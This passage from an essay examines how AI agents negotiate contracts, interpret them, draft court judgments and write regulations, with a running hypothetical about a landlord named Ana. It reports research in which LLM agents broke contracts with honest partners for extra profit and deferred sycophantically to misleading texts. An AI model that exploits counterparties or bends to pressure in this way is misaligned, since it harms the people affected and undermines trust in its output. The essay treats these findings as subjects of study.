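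The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't notice that they got worse deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for the people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. The participants were colleagues trading cheap things with their employer's money, so the dollar amounts are weak evidence about other markets. The failure to notice is more worrying, because people who can't tell they got a bad deal on a bike are unlikely to spot a bad deadline in a lease.

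A more capable AI model does not always negotiate a larger share of the gains from a contract. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer with private information about demand agreed on a quantity and a payment with a supplier. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagship models never did. But the split of the gains depended more on which company made the model than on its capability. When models from the same company bargained with each other, buyers got 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's highly capable flagship kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. The largest factor was how patient an agent was instructed to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain.

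Blunders may therefore fade as models improve, but competent agents could still differ in how they divide the gains. Some quirks even help people in a weak position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave agents strong or weak bargaining positions and found that most of them ignored the difference, so sellers under pressure still opened with very high prices. A tenant who urgently needs a flat might do well with an agent like that. All these experiments dealt with prices, quantities or similar features of a deal, so they don't show whether a weaker agent also gives away more of its user's legal rights.

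### Terms that adjust themselves after signing

Agents can also keep changing a deal after both sides have signed it. Contracts have long included terms that change, such as rents that follow a price index or mortgage rates that follow a central bank's, but both sides can look up those numbers and neither controls them. By contrast, a clause that sets the fee at whatever the landlord's software calculates each month, or that incorporates a company's "current" terms, lets one side change the obligation without changing the wording. European Union law has treated some of these clauses as suspect since 1993, when a directive on consumer contracts listed terms that let a business alter the contract without a valid reason stated in it.

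Kolt objects to laws that adapt in real time because they would lack the generality and publicity that law needs. Contracts never had to be general, so only the concern about publicity applies to them. That concern is serious, since a person cannot plan around a duty that may be different next month.

Renegotiation raises a related problem that economists call hold-up. One party spends money in reliance on a deal, and the other then uses this to demand better terms. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether an option, a right to trade at a price fixed in advance, protects the party who spent the money. In 1,440 contract games, options that the agents could renegotiate did not prevent hold-up.

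Agents are also poor at planning for trouble. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had pairs of agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary English and then carry it out over several weeks, with changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. In one setting with high uncertainty, only three of nine model pairings wrote contracts that benefited both sides. Unless prompted, the agents seldom added clauses for what should happen if something went wrong. They also exploited partners who kept their word, breaking the contract for extra profit in 16 to 90% of runs, depending on the setting. Instructions against cheating, or institutional incentives, cut this to between 2.8 and 13.1%. Agents that behave like this need courts or something like them, and they leave many gaps in their contracts for an interpreter to fill.

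### The dispute over AI interpretation

Arbel and Hoffman proposed that courts ask large language models for help interpreting contracts. Judges now rely on dictionaries and Latin maxims, or on expensive evidence about what the parties intended. A model would be cheap to use, and Arbel and Hoffman think it would often be good enough.

One case Arbel and Hoffman examined involved a Florida prenuptial agreement. It required Mark Famiglio to pay Jennie Famiglio a sum that depended on how long they had been married when "a" divorce petition was filed. She filed after seven years, dropped the case, and filed again after ten. She would receive $2.7 million based on the first filing or $4.2 million based on the second. The court chose the first. Arbel and Hoffman asked OpenAI's davinci-003 which filing counted and checked the probability it gave each possible next word. The probability of "second"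 was more than a hundred times that of "first".

Arbel and Hoffman also returned to the lawsuits over Hurricane Katrina, in which insurers refused to pay for flood damage and homeowners argued that "flood" did not cover water from badly built levees. Language models represent phrases as long lists of numbers, which can be compared to measure how closely two phrases are related. Across ten models, neither natural nor man-made causes of flooding were consistently closer to the policy's exclusion clause. Arbel and Hoffman took this as support for the appeal court, which had ruled for the insurers. They warned that plausible answers may be inaccurate and that results depend on how the question is asked, so in a case about Duke Ellington's royalties they asked 20 versions of the question ten times each.

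Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein reran some of these tests in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026). OpenAI had withdrawn davinci-003, so they used the successor it recommended, and "first" became more than twice as likely as "second". Small changes in wording also changed the answer. In a sentence beginning "the date of the", the same model made "second" five times more likely. When they turned the question into multiple choice, GPT-3.5 picked option A about 91% of the time, whichever date it stood for. When they swapped the spouses' names, the rate at which GPT-4 Turbo immediately committed to the second date rose from 18% to 49%.

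In the Katrina case, the result depended on two technical choices about how to compare the lists of numbers. With the same models and phrases, the four combinations of those choices gave four different results, and changing both choices reversed the original finding.

Arbel and Hoffman suggested checking one model against another and observed that better models tend to agree. Grimmelmann and colleagues answer that models can agree for bad reasons, since Claude 3 Sonnet also preferred option A regardless of its content. Their deeper objection is that predicting likely text does not measure what a community of speakers means by a word. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) conclude that training on huge amounts of text is not enough to prepare models to judge ordinary meaning. *Not ready for the bench*, a study whose abstract beSpacific reposted, found only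 a weak to moderate match between models' answers and human judgments.

Most of the models that Grimmelmann and colleagues tested are now very old, and a current one is unlikely to change its answer because of the order of two options. Human judges are inconsistent too. In the Katrina litigation, the trial and appeal courts disagreed about whether "flood" was ambiguous. The reruns therefore don't show that models will always be worse than judges, but they do show how a contract's effect could change without anyone editing it. If a Florida court had committed itself to OpenAI's recommended model, the same prenuptial agreement would have been worth $1.5 million more to Jennie Famiglio before a routine software update than after it.

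### The case for better bargains

AI could also help ordinary people get much more from their contracts. People ignore standard terms because reading them takes hours and finding out what they mean takes a lawyer. An agent could read every phone contract on the market in a minute, flag the one with a 30-day deadline and ask for a year instead. Arbel and Hoffman cite a finding that low-income Americans got inadequate help or none for 86% of their civil legal problems. They argue that if anyone could cheaply predict how a court would read a contract, businesses would gain less from breaking their promises and betting that the customer can't afford to sue.

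Companies might then have to compete on contract terms as well as price. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that people with weaker agents tend to lose, but argues that agents could do much to reduce online platforms' power over their users. It mentions two proposed remedies for the inequality: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability.

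Project Deal offers some support for this hope. The agents found trades that people were glad to make, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. Liang and Xu's flagship models reached agreement reliably without signing anything ruinous. But neither experiment tested whether people end up with better clauses, which the optimistic case depends on. An agent that reads contracts well is not enough if every bank has the same arbitration clause and none will negotiate. For banks to change it, enough customers' agents would have to turn down cheap offers with bad terms, and their users would have to want them to. The homeowner who asked only for a low price and a dry house by winter has given the agent no reason to turn down such an offer.

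### One clause in Ana's lease

Ana's agent starts using a new standard lease. The only change from the old one is a clause that sends disputes to an online resolution service "under its current rules" instead of to the courts. Many real tenancy laws would forbid this, but the statute in Ana's country allows it. The agent checked other leases in town and found the clause in most of them. The summary Ana receives lists it as "standard dispute terms", and she signs.

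At first she is better off. Her tenant falls two months behind on rent, and within three weeks the service orders payment, for a fee of 50. The court would have taken about four months and cost her roughly 1,000.

The next year the service starts requiring landlords to claim for damage within 14 days of a tenant leaving. Nobody has to amend the lease, because it refers to whatever rules are current. The tenant moves out, and a month later the kitchen floor starts to lift where a washing machine had been leaking. The tenancy statute gives Ana two years to sue, but the service rejects her claim as late, and the court won't hear it because she agreed to use the service. She saved 950 the year before, but now she must pay 3,000 for the repair, and she no longer has the right to a judge, reasons for the decision or an appeal.

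Ana's old tenant has gained from this, but the next one may not, since the same rules give tenants only 14 days to reclaim a deposit. Ana could hire a human letting agent, but the agent would probably give her the same lease. Once most landlords in the country use that lease, the statute's two-year limit will apply to hardly anyone, although no legislator voted to shorten it.

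## Court decisions prepared or made by AI

Landlords and tenants whose leases leave them free to sue may still get a decision that AI helped write. Before a judge signs a judgment, someone has to write the complaint, research the law, summarize the evidence and prepare a first draft of the reasons. Lawyers and clerks have always done much of this. If AI takes over their part, a human remains the judge of record, and litigants see the same courthouse, forms and signature.

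### How much judges use AI

The best figures for American judges come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). In December 2025 they emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges below the Supreme Court, and 112 answered. Just over 60% of those had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Only two judges (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and two (1.8%) said they used it to make decisions.

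The survey's numbers are not very reliable. Nearly four in five of the judges who got the email didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI or unusually willing to admit using it. Only six appeal court judges took part. Fifteen judges who said they didn't use AI in their work had reported earlier in the same survey that they used particular AI tools, including three who used them every week.

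Judges also don't always know whether AI is used in their own chambers. About a quarter had no official policy on AI, and some couldn't say whether their clerks used it. One judge used no AI tools but received research from a spouse who did. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report their staff's use of AI than to exaggerate it. The survey is also a year old, so its findings may be out of date, and it left out the state courts, which hear nearly all American tenancy cases.

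### From the complaint to the signature

Litigants often use AI in a case before the court does. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports that more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, showed signs of AI-assisted drafting, up from almost none in 2022. Such estimates depend heavily on the detector's settings, and one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints. The researchers therefore calibrated their method on filings that were almost certainly written with AI because they cited invented cases.

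A tenant who could never afford a lawyer can now file a decent complaint with AI. Some of these complaints have merit, and the court has to deal with all of them. The Stanford researchers warn that a wave of AI-generated cases could overwhelm courts and delay justice for vulnerable people. If a court's caseload doubles but its budget doesn't, it will struggle to turn down software that drafts judgments.

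Once a complaint is filed, the judge or a clerk researches the law. Some judges ask a chatbot directly. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes an animal cruelty case in which Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals tested a claim about common knowledge by asking a chatbot whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day. More often the question is which earlier cases are relevant, and the well-known danger is that AI will invent cases. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had AI write another version. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the AI version were fake.

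A clerk can catch fake cases by looking them up, but a skewed selection of real ones is harder to detect. If a search tool returns five genuine judgments that accepted short notice and leaves out fifty that didn't, the clerk will find every case cited and the judge will still get the law wrong.

Models can also rely too heavily on the material they find. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,127 generated multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing it. The models were given the relevant passages with misleading changes, such as a different date of entry into force. They tended to follow the altered passages even where these contradicted what they had learned in training, and larger models did so more. The models tested, among them Gemini 2.5 Flash and several small open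 ones, are weak by current standards, and answering multiple-choice questions differs from deciding cases. Still, the results suggest that a lawyer who misquotes a statute could mislead a model assisting a judge.

The summary of the facts comes next. A judge who reads a three-page summary of a 400-page file depends on whoever decided what to include. If a tenant's messages mention a sick child and the summary leaves this out because no legal rule refers to it, the judge can't weigh the child's illness. Appeal courts mostly accept the trial court's findings of fact, so an omission at this stage tends to go uncorrected.

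In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh separates two jobs that AI could do in drafting decisions. It could write up a result the judge has already chosen, or it could propose the result as well. A judge who asks for a draft before reaching a view gets a proposed result, even without meaning to ask for one. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the layout of the screen shapes what judges do with a model's output. Showing a judge one finished draft encourages the judge to sign it, while showing two competing readings would at least require a choice between them.

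A judge's signature makes a judgment binding, however little thought went into it. In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which a litigant had sued a state judge for allegedly relying wholly on AI in a ruling. Judges are normally immune from such lawsuits, but the litigant argued that a ruling without any human thought behind it was not a judicial act, so the immunity didn't apply. Judge Gloria Navarro disagreed, because issuing rulings is a normal judicial function and the immunity covers even malicious ones.

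As Volokh explained in Reason, nobody has established that the state judge did this. Under the decision, the lawsuit would fail even if the allegation were true. The litigant could still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint. An appeal court can correct a wrong ruling without knowing who wrote it. But it is hard to prove that no human considered a case, because a signed ruling doesn't show whether the judge read the draft.

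### AI arbitrators

Arbitration lets people try AI decision-makers without changing any court. *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Feiner's article in The Verge, profiles Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan under whom the American Arbitration Association has built an AI arbitrator. The system started with construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing, and a human arbitrator reviews each draft award.

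Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) want to go faster. Their paper, *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, advertises Arbitrus, a system they say performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They are selling the system, so the comparison needs an outside check. They also predict that private AI arbitration, helped by the Federal Arbitration Act, will gradually outcompete the public courts. That would be a case of layering, because the courts would stay open while fewer and fewer disputes reached them.

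Volokh favors testing AI decision-making in arbitration because the parties have consented to arbitrate. A consumer group and a business group could agree beforehand on test cases and the answers an AI arbitrator should give. Such an agreement would be a much better safeguard than consent by small print.

### How models decide cases

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), the best-known comparison of human and AI judges, gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment was a simulated war crimes appeal in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various instructions but could not make the model behave more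 like the judges.

GPT-4o is now outdated, but a follow-up by Posner and Saran, *Silicon Formalism*, supports the same conclusion. Human judges and a GPT model had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and made some mistakes, while the model made none, whether the law was a firm rule or a flexible standard. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but they concede that a judge who departs from a flexible standard may be using the discretion it gives.

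Posner doesn't take these results as a victory for AI. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, was amused by a similar argument in *Judge AI*, that because the model decided as students did, and students are surely worse judges than professionals, the model must be worse too. This argument is too hasty. Human judges' ability to depart from a rule that would do harm is valuable, but in the experiment they were responding to how likeable the defendant was, so an unlikeable defendant with a good legal argument would have preferred to be judged by the students.

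Unlike the two earlier experiments, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used cases where the law didn't point to an answer. The cases were 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Then 20 other set-ups, some of them the same models with different settings, decided the cases after reading the facts and one argument from each side.

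Suttle and Lillis drew the arguments at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if the quality of the advocate made no difference. The stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71% of the time, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time. Good lawyers also win more often before human judges, and a judge who can't be persuaded by any argument isn't giving the parties a hearing. But if a bank's agent argues better than its customer's, an AI judge won't remove the bank's advantage.

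The order of the arguments also affected the outcome, which is harder to defend. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the two sides, the winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 14 to 17% with GPT-5.1, and in 58% with a small model, GPT-5 nano, on its lowest reasoning setting. The larger models were clearly more consistent, so this problem may shrink, but a court that bought a small model to save money would have more of it.

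Suttle and Lillis found that arguing with a model can be an unreliable way for a judge to test its draft decision. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decide a case and then gave it an argument for the other side. When its first answer was left out of the prompt, the model switched sides in 11% of trials. When the prompt included that answer, followed by the same argument from the user, it switched in 55%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no comparable increase. A judge who already favours the landlord in a dispute can keep arguing with a model that switches this easily until the draft favours the landlord too, and then mistake the result for a second opinion.

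In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 2026 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 110 US Supreme Court cases with a dissent. Given only the facts and the legal question, the models sided with the majority about 91% of the time. This may mostly reflect memorized outcomes, since the Court had decided all the cases by June 2025. Zheng and colleagues then asked the models to predict how a particular justice would vote, given a profile of the justice's legal philosophy without the justice's name. For justices who had dissented, the share of correct answers rose from 9% to 41%.

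So instructions can move current models away from their default answer, at least when the task is to predict a judge's decision. This helps a court that wants to see a case from several angles. It also gives whoever writes the standing instructions for a court's drafting tool some influence over the court's judgments, even though those instructions are not part of any statute.

### Why a consistent lean matters more than random error

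Much of the criticism of AI judging concerns answers that change for no good reason. *Not ready for the bench* reports that Jonathan Choi produced 2,000 rephrasings of each of five questions of interpretation and found models unreliable when the wording changed. Grimmelmann and colleagues concluded from results of this kind that models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

But people vary too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) used Choi's data to measure how far individual answers fell from the human average. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were off by about 20 to 24 percentage points, and the typical person was off by 21 to 23. Each model was about as good a guide to what people in general think as one person picked at random.

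One judge's mistakes in one courtroom do limited damage. Suppose a hundred judges independently misjudge a notice period by about ten days each, some setting it too long and some too short. Many litigants get a slightly wrong result, but the errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by only about a day. The decisions also visibly conflict, so someone will appeal. Now suppose the hundred judges all sign drafts from one model that sets the period three days too short. Each error is smaller and no two decisions conflict, but the average stays three days too short however many cases the courts hear, which in effect shortens the legal notice period by three days.

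Models do have leanings of this kind, and some are very strong. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can get full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Both models are old, and they were advising a party rather than judging a case. Still, a procurement office that had chosen between them on price would also have chosen between two theories of contract law.

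The split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used show the same thing in a milder form. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each had a statistically significant preference for one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, although experienced judges had disagreed about every one.

Different models can also favor the same reading of an unclear rule. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same answers to a Thai bar exam. Everyone agreed on points that the marking rules settled, but on points the rules didn't cover, the examiners split two to one between two sensible readings. Of the 26 models, 22 graded at or near the majority's reading, and none consistently adopted the other one. With human judges, a reading that a third of them hold wins some cases and may eventually persuade a higher court. For example,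 the reading that opened Canada's Senate to women had lost in the Supreme Court of Canada the year before. If every court used one of those 22 models, a minority reading would rarely win.

Such a bias can arise without anyone intending it. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, object that private interests shape language models. A company may train its model to sound cautious or agreeable because customers like it, and that training could also affect what counts as "reasonable" in a tenancy case.

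Models might also help judges see how much people disagree. *Generative Gap Filling* mentions that Johannes Kruse accurately simulated the answers of 2,835 people to questions about ordinary meaning, and Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, asks whether AI can predict what ordinary people find reasonable. If a tool showed a judge that 60% of people would call six weeks' notice reasonable and 40% wouldn't, the judge would still have to choose between the two views, whereas in a finished draft that choice has already been made.

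### Equitable and codified justice

An unbiased model could still change what courts provide. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman argue in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) that AI will move courts from "equitable justice", which relies on a judge's moral discretion in the individual case, towards "codified justice", which favours standard procedures and consistent results. Codified justice is older than AI. A Jotwell review of the article cites as examples the federal sentencing guidelines and the tables that officials use to award disability benefits.

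Re and Solow-Niederman argue that codified justice will attract courts because it is cheap, and that companies will have a product to sell. As courts buy it, people get used to fast, uniform decisions and start to see discretion as a flaw. Eventually the law itself may change to suit the technology. For example, some American definitions of murder require a "malignant heart", and deciding whether a defendant had one takes a moral judgment. Re and Solow-Niederman imagine reformers replacing this requirement with something an AI system can measure, because waiting for a human to assess the defendant's heart would seem inefficient.

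Substantive drift would come before any such amendment, while the statute still had its moral words but courts had begun to treat them as a checklist. In Pound's view, lenient juries made the old American law of employment tolerable. A judge who behaved like GPT-4o in the war crimes experiment would also have applied that law as written, without the juries' leniency.

Volokh replies that critics compare AI with an ideal judge whom few litigants ever meet. His "Ordinary Schlub Criterion" requires an AI judge only to match the average person who would otherwise do the job. Human judges can be prejudiced about race, sex or class, and they may favour lawyers who are friends or who donated to their election campaigns. Volokh expects a good AI judge to be cheaper, quicker and less prone to some of these biases, which would help poor and middle-class litigants most. It could also write out its reasons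 for every ruling, whereas busy human judges often give one line.

Louisiana's voter registration supports Volokh here, since a machine that applied the rules literally would have failed the white applicant whose gibberish the registrar passed. For a tenant who can't afford to sue, the alternative to a formalist machine is no ruling at all, rather than a ruling by a wise judge.

Volokh proposes testing AI judges against human ones. Experts, such as retired judges, would read opinions by both without knowing which was which, and say which ones persuaded them. An AI that did at least as well as the average human would pass, and could then be allowed to decide cases instead of only drafting opinions. He compares this to a law firm that stops checking an associate's every brief once the associate becomes a partner.

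The test is sensible, but the experts read opinions one at a time, and a lean of three days can't be seen in any single opinion. A model that always chose the shorter end of a reasonable range could persuade the experts every time and pass the test, after which the reviewer would stop checking its drafts. To catch the lean, the experts would have to compare hundreds of decisions, taken together, with what human judges had done before.

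Posner doubts that written reasons help as much as Volokh hopes, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. He says the same of human judges, whose published opinions often give an "official story" that leaves out their real motives. AI learns from those opinions, so it may reproduce the official story without the experience and outside pressures that shaped the actual decisions. In close cases he would rather have a person decide, even arbitrarily, "so we can argue about it".

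### "Reasonable notice" in Ana's town

After losing her claim over the kitchen floor, Ana tells her agent to go back to the old six-page lease, so that disputes with her next tenant will go to court. The tenancy is open-ended, and the statute lets either side end it with "reasonable notice". Judges in her town have usually taken this to mean about 60 days. They have accepted 40 when a flat was easy to let again, and required 90 when a family would have had to move in the middle of the school year.

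The court now has a tool that drafts judgments. For each dispute, it finds recent judgments about notice, works out a typical notice period and writes a judgment, which a human judge reads and signs. Suppose its drafts set periods three days shorter than the average of the judgments they cite. This might happen because the tool gives slightly more weight to short, clearly written judgments, which tend to come from easy cases where little notice was needed. In the first year the typical period is 57 days, well within the range judges have always allowed, so they sign without hesitation. The next year's drafts cite those judgments, and the typical period falls to 54 days. After five years it is 45 days.

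Ana's tenant then leaves on 45 days' notice. She needs 60 days to find a new one, so she loses half a month's rent, which is 500, and sues for it. She loses the case. The judgment arrives in three weeks instead of four months, is clearly written, and cites a dozen genuine cases. She could appeal, but that would cost more than 500, and the appeal court would see a decision that agrees with every other recent one.

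The following spring she decides to sell the flat empty, and now the short notice suits her. Her new tenant has two children with exams in June. Five years earlier, a judge might well have given the family 90 days. But the tool stays close to the typical case, so its draft gives them 47 days and mentions the exams in a sympathetic sentence. The judge likes the sentence and signs the draft.

Someone would have to compare this year's judgments with those from before the court bought the tool to notice that "reasonable notice" is now about two weeks shorter. Ana has no reason to pay for that comparison, and her tenant has to find somewhere to live within 47 days.

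## Regulations written and applied by AI

Few people take a dispute over 500 to a judge, as Ana did. Most deal with the law at a counter or on a website, where an official or a program applies a rule to them and they accept the answer. That rule usually comes from the regulations officials wrote to fill in a statute's details, the guidance they wrote to explain those regulations, and the software they bought to apply both. AI can now help draft all of these texts, and it can also take over from the official at the counter.

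### From statute to software

In the United States, the texts closest to the citizen are also the easiest to change:

| Text | Who writes it | What it usually takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | A vote in both houses and the president's signature |
| Regulation | A federal agency | Public notice, a comment period and published reasons |
| Guidance | The same agency | An official's approval |
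| Software | The agency's programmers or a contractor | A new version |

Agencies write regulations to settle questions that a statute leaves open, and issue guidance to settle questions that the regulations leave open. Changing either can change what the law gives people. The Fair Labor Standards Act entitles most American employees to extra pay for overtime but exempts people who do administrative work, which a Labor Department regulation defines. In 2006 the department advised that mortgage loan officers were typically exempt. In 2010 it advised the opposite, which gave loan officers a claim to overtime although neither the Act nor the regulation had changed. Lenders complained that the department should have consulted the public first, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that it didn't have to.

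Guidance isn't supposed to bind anyone, but the Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) acknowledges that companies change their conduct to match it, and requires officials to estimate in good faith what this will cost. A trucking company could ignore the guidance and defend its own reading of the regulation in court, but following the guidance is usually cheaper.

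Software leaves clerks even less discretion than written guidance does. A clerk who thinks the guidance makes no sense for a particular applicant can sometimes set it aside, but may have no way to override a program that rejects the application. Programmers also have to turn words like "normally" or "adequate" into conditions a computer can test. Language models can work with the vague words directly, but their instructions then affect the result, as they do for a court's drafting tool.

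### Plans and published rules

The most ambitious American plan for AI-written regulations comes from the Transportation Department, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. In December 2025, the department showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft them. According to ProPublica, the presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work, and called most of what goes into a rule's preamble, its published explanation, "word salad". He asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a formal proposal. One employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation.

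The next month the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The department had meanwhile lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

The 30 days cover only the first part of the process. After the White House review, the department still has to publish the proposal, collect comments and write a final version. If a regulation would cost the economy at least $100 million a year, the department's own procedural rule of April 2026 also requires it either to consult the public before it makes a proposal or to publish a second proposal for comment.

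ProPublica reported that the department had already used AI to draft one then-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has since proposed rules on subjects from emergency medical kits to pilots with diabetes, but its *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists them by date and title, so an outsider can't tell from the list whether Gemini drafted any of them. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported in August that the department was using AI agents to sort public comments, a more modest use for which the evidence is firmer.

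In a second American programme, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) set out in 2025 to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Its AI tool, SweetREX, ran mainly on Gemini and was named after Christopher Sweet, an economics undergraduate who worked for DOGE. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that the tool looked for rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or classified people by race.

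The housing department, HUD, saw a presentation of SweetREX in the summer of 2025. *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a reviewers' guide among the documents later obtained by the legal group Democracy Forward, describes a spreadsheet with one row for each section of the regulations. Staff could type corrections into yellow cells, and a language model would work them into the draft rules. The guide said the tool focused on deletions and told staff to make additions and major revisions elsewhere. According to FedScoop, the 2025 presentation treated elimination as "the default case".

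Sources disagree about how much HUD used the tool. In *FAR from the APA*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem write that DOGE used SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations. The tool also reportedly wrote all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. HUD staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to justify themselves in writing. But Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the programme, says it is unclear whether DOGE ever used the tool and notes that HUD has not commented. The figures for both agencies appeared in a DOGE presentation that The Washington Post obtained in July 2025, so they are partly promotional. A recommendation to delete a section also does not by itself remove it from the regulations.

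DOGE had hoped to remove about 100,000 rules but missed its deadline by a wide margin. In July 2026, the administration's regulatory plan targeted 702, according to *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations in push to save $1.5T* (Revell, 2026). The two numbers may not count the same thing, since one action can delete many sections, but most of the promised deletions had clearly not yet been made.

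Deleting a regulation can be substantive drift even though it changes the law's form, because the statute above it keeps its wording. If Congress requires subsidised homes to be safe and HUD deletes the section on smoke alarms, tenants keep the statutory promise of safety but lose the rule that set out what landlords had to do. An agency is entitled to make that choice, but it is less clear that the agency has actually chosen when the software proposes a thousand deletions and only keeping a rule requires a written argument.

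In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to work on laws as well as regulations. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the cabinet's secretary general, Maryam Al Hammadi, described the system as still in development. It should make lawmaking up to 70% faster, and the government hopes to offer it to legislators and public bodies in 2027. The system would connect laws with court rulings, public services and public opinion, find gaps, and propose drafts for specialists to review. It would also monitor in real time how the resulting laws work, so the same AI could propose a rule and supply the evidence that it worked.

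### Whether reviewing a draft is enough

In all three programmes, humans review the drafts. American law specifies in unusual detail what officials must do before a regulation takes effect. Since 1946, the Administrative Procedure Act has required agencies to publish most proposed regulations, consider the public's comments and explain the final version. People harmed by a regulation can usually sue, and the court must set the regulation aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

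The leading case on this standard involved the Transportation Department. In 1977 it ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, which it expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new president, it withdrew the order because most carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that before withdrawing the order, the department had to explain why it didn't require airbags instead. An agency may not ignore an important part of the problem or rely on factors that Congress did not want it to consider. The standard covers repeals as well as new rules, so SweetREX's deletions would have to meet it, as would Gemini's drafts.

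Supporters of AI drafting can point out that senior officials have rarely written their own regulations. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it let subordinates sift and analyse the evidence. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court added that judges should not question an official about how he reached his decision. Agencies have also long outsourced routine work. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to photocopy public comments, cut them up and sort the pieces. On this view, an official who reads a Gemini draft, understands it and adopts its reasons has done what the law requires.

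In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) accepts the comparison with junior staff but thinks it rules out plans as ambitious as the Transportation Department's. Managers have to check what their juniors write, so an agency should generate no more text than its staff have time to evaluate. It also shouldn't use AI where checking the answer takes as long as working it out. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one judgment, but checking a model's claim that the rule fits every relevant judgment would mean redoing the research.

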